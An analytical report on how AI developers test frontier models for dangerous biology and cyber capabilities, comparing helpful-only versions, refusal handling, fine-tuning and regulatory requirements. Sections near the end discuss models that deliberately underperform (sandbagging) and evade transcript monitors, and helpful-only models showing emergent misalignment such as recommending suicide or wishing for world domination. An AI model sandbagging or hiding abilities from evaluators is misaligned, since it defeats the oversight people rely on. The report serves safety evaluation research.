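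Light benchmarks also can't measure how much each model would gain from fine-tuning. This matters most if the earlier model was closed and the developer plans to publish the new one's weights. In that case, equal scores shouldn't be enough for an exemption, because publication creates a new scenario in which outsiders retrain the model. The code lists release strategy and the removal of safeguards as sources of risk.

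Small increases could also add up, because a model that qualifies for the exemption can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. After five releases that each gained 2 points, the latest model would score 10 points above the original. The developer would have to argue that none of those steps materially increased the risk, but the text does not clearly require it to compare the latest model with the first.

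### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

The code requires "adequate" access but doesn't list exactly what an outside evaluator should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and links each to one of the standards in the glossary's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Main access to the model | Standard in the code | Suggested use |
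|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities behind the model's answers | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internal activity and fine-tuning with a custom training objective | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

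Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only access in their minimum, while ordinary fine-tuning begins at AL2. They base the minimum partly on Measure 3.5. If developers have to share their least restricted versions after release, sharing them before release should create similar costs and security risks. This argument doesn't help if no helpful-only version exists.

The paper counts fine-tuning as state of the art because companies have already offered it to some outside evaluators. It also describes AL2 as clearly feasible for developers, since evaluators can work through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. A custom training objective lets evaluators change what the training rewards, which may help them find hidden abilities. When the paper appeared, no outside evaluator had publicly tried such deep access on a closed model.

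The proposal is persuasive about helpful-only access, but it may set the minimum too low for fine-tuning. Outside evaluators have to follow Appendix 3, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The paper's own classification suggests that this calls for AL2 access. An evaluator with only AL1 access might meet the standard for a minor update, but would find it harder for a much more capable model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about current access.

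All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most tests under the code. Evaluators have often had much less. According to the paper, outside teams had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time for fine-tuning even if the developer allowed it.

### What US instruments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not mention helpful-only versions, and it mentions fine-tuning only when defining how to count the computing power used to train a model.

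SB 53 penalises large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks. This gives a company a legal reason to carry out helpful-only testing or fine-tuning if its framework promises it, but a company that promises neither is free to skip them.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also mentions board oversight. These commitments cover who checks a company's work, but not which version of a model the company must test or whether it must fine-tune the model. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that minimum standards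 for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could address both questions.

Congress has passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senators Schatz and Warner have introduced a separate bill for an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

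None of these reported provisions requires a helpful-only version or fine-tuning. Government evaluators working inside a company would be in a good position to ask for both, but the final law and the regulator's rules would determine whether the company had to agree.

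## Helpful-only testing by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The EU code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about their elicitation methods. Anthropic had reported using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had mentioned custom post-training for GPT-5, such as helpful-only versions, but had not specified which tests used it. Google DeepMind's entry, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts and prompting. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned".

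Those five developers may have done more testing than they published. But three of their models (Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6) were open-weight, so there was little public evidence of testing for some of the models that outsiders could most easily retrain. None of the eight entries mentions training on the dangerous task itself, unless OpenAI's "custom post-training" included it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from September 2026, give much more detail. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

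| Developer and model | Tests | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version for several scores |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Work with human experts on known and novel weapons | Mostly the earlier helpful-only version |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Known biological threats | Version that refuses, scored in two ways |
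| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Novel biological threats | Both versions on three tests, one score on a fourth |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, deception | No helpful-only version listed |

Neither company's account of its biology tests describes task-specific fine-tuning or gives a reason for leaving it out.

### Anthropic: one model with three levels of restriction

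Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Some customers therefore already have a less restricted version, and testing Fable alone would not show what they can do with it.

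Mythos is not a helpful-only model, however. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but found that refusals tended to lower scores in several weapons tests. For much of that work, it therefore used a third version, an earlier snapshot of the model with the training against harmful answers removed. Even this version occasionally refused. Outside evaluators also test versions with that training, without it, or both, so Anthropic cannot use the EU code's phrase "if it exists" to withhold a helpful-only model.

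Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

On two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, against a benchmark of 0.80. A few refusals could have lowered the first score below the benchmark. On a multiple-choice virology test, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1. It had already treated earlier models as if they crossed CB-1, so these results supported keeping the existing safeguards.

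Anthropic doesn't make clear exactly which version produced each score. It states in the summary that all the evaluations used the final Mythos 5.1, but in the biology chapter it attributes "several" scores on the CB-1 tests and human exercises to the earlier helpful-only version. The chapter is more specific and probably correct. Even so, readers can't calculate the safety gap, because Anthropic gives one score per test and doesn't label the version.

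The decision on CB-2 was less obvious. In one automated test, the final Mythos 5.1 designed RNA sequences and predicted how well other sequences would work. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on design and the 90th percentile on prediction. Using the final version was reasonable because these tests resemble ordinary research and Anthropic did not list refusals as a problem in them.

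The evidence that the model had not crossed CB-2 came largely from people working with its helpful-only version. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers said the model rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans and presented guesses as reliable figures. Anthropic decided that these weaknesses kept it below CB-2.

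Better prompts and software reduced some weaknesses, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Task-specific fine-tuning would have been a further check. A specialist team could plausibly train a model to give more reliable laboratory figures, though training it to produce original ideas would probably be harder. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's definition of CB-2 might be able to do such training if it had the weights. Without them, it would have to use Mythos or Fable as supplied, and Anthropic's tests are much closer to that situation.

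Anthropic decided that the successor, Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also reported that no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The same objection would apply to a fine-tuned model, because a higher score after fine-tuning can't settle the decision if nobody has said how many days or points would be too many.

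Testing only the public version causes a different problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators who ran Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, reported that it refused about 35% of them. When the system flagged a science question as cybersecurity or biology, it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change only in a separate log. The evaluators had to separate the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those where Opus 4.8 contributed. Anyone who missed the log entries could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

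### OpenAI: two ways of allowing for refusals

OpenAI also has two thresholds for biology, similar to Anthropic's. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI handled refusals differently at each level.

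For High, OpenAI tested a model that refuses and reported two scores. The first is based on the model's answers as given. The second counts every refusal OpenAI detected as a success, as METR's guidelines allow, and OpenAI calls it a conservative upper bound.

| Test for the High threshold | Expert-based threshold | Score as answered | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
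| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting every refusal in Astra's favour changed the outcome of only one test. On tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down), it raised the score from below the threshold to above it. Astra was already above the threshold on two other tests, and it remained below on published protocols even with the adjustment.

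Astra got 38 of that test's 60 questions right, and the adjustment added the 16 it refused. The threshold was 48, so a helpful-only version of equal ability would have had to get at least 10 of those 16 right. This is plausible, since Astra got 38 of the other 44 right. But the questions it refused may have been harder, and random guessing on four-option questions would yield only about 4 of the 16. Running a helpful-only version on this test would have given a much clearer answer than a range from 63% to 90%.

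Counting refusals as successes also makes it harder to compare models over time. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. A model can therefore appear more capable because it refuses more often. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution, and two of the four tests would have supported that rating without any adjustment.

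The virology results also show how difficult it is to compare companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to have used the same test, since each took it from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and cited an expert average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while Astra scored 55.8% or 63.1% depending on how refusals are counted, so either model could rank higher. Anthropic compared its model's score with the experts' average, while OpenAI used an approximation of their 80th percentile.

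For Critical, OpenAI planned to rely on four tests of biological design and gave helpful-only scores for three of them. Removing refusals made little difference:

- On predicting how mutations change a human protein, the released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60.
- On predicting whether coronaviruses can enter different mammals' cells, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.
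- On predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve, where a lower score is better, they were 13.13 and 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40.

These tests may contain little that the released model refuses, or the helpful-only version may have lost enough ability to offset the gain from not refusing. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, refusals were not the main reason Astra fell short of the thresholds, which OpenAI set provisionally with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts.

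Fine-tuning might have made more difference than removing refusals. In the protein test, the model receives experimental results for about half of the mutations and has to predict the rest. Someone with more data of this kind could fine-tune the model on it. OpenAI listed scaffolding and prompting among the methods it had tried, and described its results as a lower bound because it acknowledged that fine-tuning or more prompting could bring out abilities its tests had missed. That description is fair, but an upper bound would be more useful for deciding whether a model is safely below Critical.

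OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Fine-tuning could not have raised this rating, but it could still have shown how strong the safeguards needed to be. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first, so access depends on who the user is, as it does with Mythos.

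Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out eleven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) keeps separate biology tests for High and Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra kept the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity but rose to High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had been below that level in September. When successive models can cross a threshold within a few months, even a modest underestimate of a model's capabilities can delay safeguards until after they are needed.

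### Google DeepMind: many attempts, but no helpful-only version listed

The Future of Life Institute's entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes considerable effort of other kinds. Google DeepMind gave the model 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks and 50 attempts at tests of whether it could deceive its developers. For machine-learning research, the company compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. It used open-ended questions and multi-turn conversations in weapons tests.

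Repeated attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds by chance, but they help much less against refusals, because a model that reliably declines a request about pathogens will probably decline it fifty times. Long conversations may get around some refusals, but the results then depend on the tester's persuasion skills as well as the model's knowledge. The entry lists no helpful-only version, though Google DeepMind may still have used one.

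Bowen and colleagues found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous capability results only for versions with safeguards. Google noted, without giving refusal rates, that the model refused more often than its predecessors. Meanwhile, Google's cloud platform let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro without restrictions on the training data, so customers could remove refusals that Google had left in place during its tests.

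These accounts cover models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how Google tested Gemini 4. For Gemini 1.5, though, there was a strong case for a helpful-only test, even if tests only need to match what customers can do.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues published their position paper in March 2025 partly because of such gaps. They found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, publishing detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not specify how often it refused or report results with safeguards in place. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to released models.

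Companies would have to report both sets of results to government bodies and tell the public at least whether a model had crossed each threshold. They would also have to test how easily someone could get around the safeguards, including through fine-tuning services. Government agencies would get secure access to the versions without safeguards so they could check the results themselves.

The two results place a model in one of four groups, each with different consequences for release:

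| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe as a service or with open weights | May be safe to deploy, but safeguards need work before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe as a restricted service if the developer protects the weights; not safe to publish | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

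Bowen and colleagues illustrated this by applying it to their chemistry study, in which o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% but GPT-4o complied with far more of the dangerous requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, and both, like o1, complied with 10 to 15% of the dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the released models' multiple-choice scores instead.

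If any score above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 could be released as a restricted service, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the four models has dangerous abilities, and GPT-4o only needs better safeguards before its successor arrives. Both limits are illustrative. Because the choice of limit changes the recommendations for GPT-4o and o1, publishing two scores is not much use without a justified threshold.

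The compliance figures are also rough, because a rate of 10 to 15% is only four to six requests out of 39. If a model complied with five, its true rate could be from about 6% to 27%. The study shows convincingly that GPT-4o complied more often than the others, but it can't show that the others refused reliably enough to safeguard against misuse of a dangerous model. The researchers presented it as a demonstration, not a safety assessment.

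Bowen and colleagues also answered several objections. One was that a single good argument for safety is enough. They replied that having both results also helps a developer plan ahead. For example, finding a dangerous ability behind strong refusals shows how much could go wrong if the refusals fail. This is a good argument for running both tests, but a weaker one for forcing companies to disclose every result about a harmless model.

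Another objection is that capability tests often miss what a model can do. The researchers accept this and would treat results as lower bounds, adding a safety margin. They also concede that their proposal is aimed at misuse and does little about models that might deceive their testers. They would manage the danger of creating a helpful-only model with strict security and limited access. The objection about this danger is now weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both already make such models.

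OpenAI's results for the three Critical biology tests come close to meeting this standard because they give a score for each version. Its High results are less informative because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is a guess about what the model would have answered. Anthropic did more of its work with human experts on a helpful-only version but reported its biology scores in a way that doesn't allow a comparison.

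### Whether companies should test the most capable version

Some critics think testing a helpful-only model is not enough. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, calls for tests on versions trained specifically for dangerous abilities such as designing novel bioweapons, and argues that companies underestimate the risks without them. It says only OpenAI has committed to such tests, and finds limited evidence that OpenAI has followed through.

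OpenAI did do such training on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Its account of GPT-6 Astra's capability tests mentions fine-tuning only as something that might have brought out more capability. The essay's criticism therefore still seems fair for closed models, at least in biology. The essay also suggests that companies unwilling to do full task-specific testing could make smaller improvements first.

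Defenders of current practice usually argue that a test should show what users will encounter. A company that serves a model only through its own interface controls the safeguards, and hardly any customer can produce the version that specialised training would create. Testing that version could take money and expert time away from finding jailbreaks, which affect the public product directly. It could also lead to restrictions that protect against an attack nobody outside the company can carry out.

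This is a reasonable argument, but what users encounter varies. A test of Fable does not cover a biomedical company's use of Mythos, and a test of Astra with its public restrictions does not cover use by the group given access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. By this argument, developers should at least test the least restricted version any customer can use. The risk of jailbreaks is a good reason to also test a helpful-only version, even if the company never plans to release it.

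Fine-tuning services weaken the defence further because they give users access to a fine-tuned version. Google's unrestricted service for Gemini 1.5 was a clear example. Some newer models don't raise this problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model. A developer that doesn't offer fine-tuning could reasonably postpone the extra test, as long as it runs the test before it starts offering the service.

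Weight theft is harder to dismiss, because a thief can fine-tune the model without the company's permission. Anthropic's safeguards for models it treats as having crossed CB-1 include protection against theft, and OpenAI encrypts Astra's stored versions and restricts access to them. These measures make theft less likely, but a helpful-only score still understates what a capable thief could do afterwards. A criminal group might struggle to run a frontier model at all, but a hostile state could have the computing power and specialists to retrain it.

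Task-specific training could also reveal abilities that a model is hiding. OpenAI found that Astra could remain undetected when testers instructed it to underperform deliberately. Because the testers gave that instruction, the finding doesn't mean that Astra held back in its biology tests. But it means that monitoring the model's written reasoning may not be enough to catch deliberate underperformance, so the risk of theft isn't the only reason to fine-tune models for testing.

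Nobody can test every version of a model that someone might later build. A commenter on the essay pointed out that better software around a model can also raise its performance after release. The author agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have internal versions specialised for a particular field and do not appear to test those either. Testing an existing specialised model for dangerous capabilities would avoid most of the training cost, so requiring this is much easier to justify than requiring companies to build a new one for every release.

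## Whether a helpful-only model shows all that a model can do

Anthropic and OpenAI both used helpful-only models in some of their 2026 biology tests, but neither described fine-tuning them on the dangerous tasks. Skipping this fine-tuning is reasonable if a well-prompted helpful-only model already performs about as well as it can. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out what a developer would have to show to justify skipping it, and gives a matching argument for task-specific fine-tuning.

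Both arguments concern whether a model could do better in real use than it did in the test. Neither addresses whether the testers are as skilled as real attackers. Both also depend on the model and its surroundings staying fixed, so a developer would have to repeat the tests as tools and training methods improve.

### The argument for prompting a helpful-only model

The argument has three steps:

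1. The developer lists the plausible ways the model might underperform when prompted.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely.

Redwood Research gives three examples of underperformance. A model may still be averse to harmful tasks after training to comply with them. It may imitate what a person would write instead of working out the best answer. It may also underperform deliberately (sandbagging).

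Helpful-only training can remove one of these behaviours only if the behaviour shows up during that training. Aversion to harm probably does. If the training includes some dangerous tasks, the model will balk at them and the training will correct it. Sandbagging could be limited to a few important tests, so it might never show up during helpful-only training. The developer would then have to show that sandbagging is unlikely, or fine-tune the model on the task.

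A helpful-only model may still perform below its full ability. A list of possible causes of underperformance may omit one that nobody has thought of. Helpful-only training may not cover the subject of the test, or it may stop the model from refusing without bringing out its best performance.

Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it doesn't fail easy questions while passing hard ones. If a model held back on many tasks, training might remove the habit, and if it held back on only a few, it would have suspiciously low scores on those. But testers can only recognize a score as suspiciously low if they know what to expect, and for a new kind of test they often don't.

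When Redwood Research wrote the post, it thought models were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. That is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to. Developers of the strongest models can therefore no longer rely on inability as evidence that their models aren't sandbagging.

### The argument for task-specific fine-tuning

To argue that fine-tuning has removed underperformance, a developer can divide the dangerous tasks into a training set and a test set. If the model would underperform on the test set, it should also underperform on the training set, where fine-tuning can correct it. This works if the training signal penalises underperformance enough to remove it. Redwood Research expects this to take few examples in many cases, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn, much like "do not refuse".

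The training set may not include the tasks on which a model underperforms, especially when tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set. If it underperforms on two, there is a 22% chance that both are in the test set. Developers may also make the two sets different on purpose, so that training brings out existing skills without teaching the answers, but this makes it more likely that the model underperforms only on the test.

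Flaws in the training signal can also keep a model from showing all it can do. If graders can't tell an excellent answer from a mediocre one, both earn the same reward. Examples written by people may hold a model back if it works best in an unusual way. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Developers can partly compensate by having a person spend a week judging or writing something that a model produces in five minutes, but that is expensive.

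Even a good training signal may not remove the underperformance. There may be too few examples, or the model may hold back too rarely for it to affect the training much. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding a model's successful attempts, so the model must also succeed some of the time. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted this kind of training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related ones.

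### Experiments on models built to underperform

Like METR, Redwood Research suggests testing elicitation methods on models built to underperform, such as password-locked ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which one team password-locked two models and mixed them with ordinary ones. A second team then tried to identify the locked models without knowing the password.

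Anti-refusal training cut refusals to nearly zero, but no model's scores improved and most fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, though they often used training material much closer to the test. The newer result shows that a model can stop refusing and still perform below its full ability.

Training on a single worked example of a task was much more effective. It fully restored the hidden performance on that task in both models, although the researchers established this for one of them only after the exercise had ended. The 2025 paper *The Elicitation Game* also found that, for models with hidden skills, fine-tuning worked best, while putting a few examples in the prompt worked "okay".

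The experiment also supports Redwood Research's point about coverage. One of the two models underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one of them usually improved its performance on the others. The other model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by more than unlocking its hidden ability would. On the hacking exercises, the password raised the second model's score by 13 percentage points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. Some ordinary models gained 10 points on other tests even though they had no hidden ability. A large gain is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. The cause matters much less for estimating what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker could get the same gain.

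These results may not fully apply to dangerous capability tests. Both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Underperformance that researchers train into a model may also be easier to remove than underperformance that develops by itself. For open-ended weapons research, writing a good worked example may be impossible.

### What a 2026 study found in existing helpful-only models

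*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, tested whether helpful-only training removes reluctance. The researchers examined helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two models based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen series: Jinx and a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusals removed.

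Most of these models complied with almost all harmful requests. But helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused, on a standard set of harmful requests and on several other tests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. The label "helpful-only" therefore doesn't guarantee full compliance. Anthropic had used helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4.5 in its weapons tests, though the study doesn't show that refusals lowered the scores on those tests.

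Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also often expressed regret for a harmful answer if the user asked about it afterwards. This suggests that the training changed their answers more than their underlying attitude to such requests. Such regret would matter little on a multiple-choice test, but a model that retracts its earlier advice could be less useful in a long conversation with an expert.

Refusals can also persist on particular subjects. Jinx still declined some questions on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, although its makers had trained it to comply with requests in general. A low refusal rate on a broad set of requests therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on virology questions.

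In one test of deliberate underperformance, the researchers gave each model simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than its ordinary version. The other helpful-only models did so about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often.

The written reasoning suggests that Opus 4.5 differed because the ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The helpful-only version was probably following instructions too readily rather than trying to hide its abilities from its developer. The result means that helpful-only training can make one kind of underperformance worse. It doesn't imply that Anthropic's biology scores for Opus 4.5 were too low, because dangerous capability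 tests don't usually give a model a reason to fail.

### Broader misbehaviour

Several helpful-only models also gave bad answers to harmless questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of examples causes it. Jinx was the worst, with answers that recommended dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave bad answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users more. The altered Qwen3.5 also showed some misalignment.

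OpenAI had already found a similar problem in its own helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which it used for internal evaluations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 7% of the model's answers on a misalignment test were misaligned. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem.

Misbehaviour of this kind doesn't necessarily lower a score on a knowledge test. Excessive agreement is more likely to affect results, particularly in tests where people work with the model. Most of the helpful-only models in the 2026 study went along with users' delusions. This may partly explain why Mythos 5.1 accepted weak plans in Anthropic's exercises with experts, which mostly used a helpful-only version. If so, the ordinary model would give better advice than the exercises suggested. Anthropic could check by asking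 experts to do a harmless planning exercise with both versions.

The researchers did not know how most of the existing models had been trained, so they trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple anti-refusal training reproduced many of the same problems, and misalignment generally increased as training continued.

They then ran a control to test whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, replacing the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of benign data. The resulting models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. The problems therefore seem to come from training on harmful compliance, not from fine-tuning in general.

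When OpenAI trained its helpful-only GPT-4o on certain benign datasets, the rate of misaligned answers rose to as much as three times the original 7%. Other datasets left the rate about the same or reduced it. OpenAI didn't establish whether other models behave this way, but a developer that fine-tunes a helpful-only model on a dangerous task should recheck its behaviour afterwards.

Starting from a base model doesn't avoid these problems. The 2026 study trained several open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations, and some of them still often refused harmful requests. Anti-refusal training often caused more misalignment in base models than in models that already had safety training. A developer that offers evaluators a base model as its least restricted version, which the EU code may allow, can't assume the model will answer everything.

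### Training a coherent helpful-only character

The researchers thought simple anti-refusal training was too shallow because it taught models to comply without consistently explaining why. They wrote a description of how a helpful-only model should behave and added questions and answers about it to the training. In a second version, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the description.

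| Problem | Result compared with simple anti-refusal training |
|---|---|
| Broader misbehaviour | Reduced |
| Regret after harmful answers | Reduced, and very rare with the added documents |
| Ignoring an instruction to refuse harmful requests | Reduced |
| Political censorship in Qwen models | Reduced |
| Going along with users' delusions | Still common |
| Deliberate underperformance in arithmetic | Significantly worse with the added documents |

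Compliance with harmful requests stayed high, so the improvements did not come from restoring refusals. The training also didn't seem to have just hidden the misbehaviour, because models trained with the added documents misbehaved slightly more after a harmful conversation but still much less than other helpful-only models.

Training on the added documents produced the most consistent character, but it looks like a poor choice for capability testing. Models trained this way sometimes underperformed even when the researchers had given them no goal, and their reasoning then referred to an invented one, such as getting deployed. Deliberate underperformance lowers exam scores, whereas an inconsistent character may have little effect on them. The version trained only on questions and answers therefore seems safer for testing, at least until someone fixes this problem.

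Neither version fully succeeded, and both had more problems when they answered without first reasoning in writing. Testers should therefore check a model in the mode they plan to use for the test.

### Checks before trusting a helpful-only score

Testers should count refusals in the dangerous capability test itself, including vague or half-hearted answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a workable method. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low helpfulness. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript with a suspicious score, and Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

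Anthropic also compared scores from different stages of training. Out of about 200 tasks, it found eight on which a later version did clearly worse than an earlier one. Three were weapons-related tasks that the later versions often refused, while the helpful-only version answered and scored highly. Two others were weapons-related tasks with few refusals. Anthropic didn't fully understand why those scores dropped, but it thought the cause was harmless. It used the highest score from any version in its final assessment, which is a sensible precaution when no single version is best at everything.

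For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed 500 transcripts of the helpful-only model from its automated tests on known biological and chemical weapons. It found one garbled answer and no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the grader caught every case, the true rate of sandbagging was probably below about 0.6%, which would hardly change a score.

With this method, the grader may miss cases. In the password experiment, the team reading the transcripts found nothing suspicious about one of the underperforming models, and their tools wrongly flagged ordinary ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its check could miss subtle sandbagging that a model never mentions in its reasoning. Reviewing transcripts therefore provides much better evidence about refusals than about deliberate underperformance.

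The tester also needs to know whether removing refusals damaged the model's general ability. OpenAI's anti-refusal training preserved gpt-oss's general performance, so damage isn't inevitable. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing refusals typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% in relative terms. In the earlier example, the helpful-only model scored 60 and the experts scored 65. A relative loss of only 8% would hide that the original model could match the experts.

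The simplest check is to give both versions harmless questions that require similar skills to the dangerous test. The set needs to be large, because with 100 questions per version and scores around 60%, a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. Detecting a 5-point loss would take roughly 740 questions per version, or fewer if the tester compares the two versions' answers question by question. If the helpful-only version does worse, the tester should repair it or allow for the loss when interpreting the dangerous capability score.

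Testers should also check that their instructions don't give the model a goal that conflicts with doing well. If the score is still close to a threshold, a small amount of task-specific fine-tuning is a useful final check. Little or no improvement would support relying on the helpful-only score, provided the training tasks were similar to those in the test. If the score rises substantially, the developer should use the higher score, even if it can't tell how much of the gain was hidden ability and how much came from the training.

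## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

A developer can learn how much fine-tuning adds to a helpful-only model's score by testing the model before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. It removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the resulting model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and rival open-weight models.

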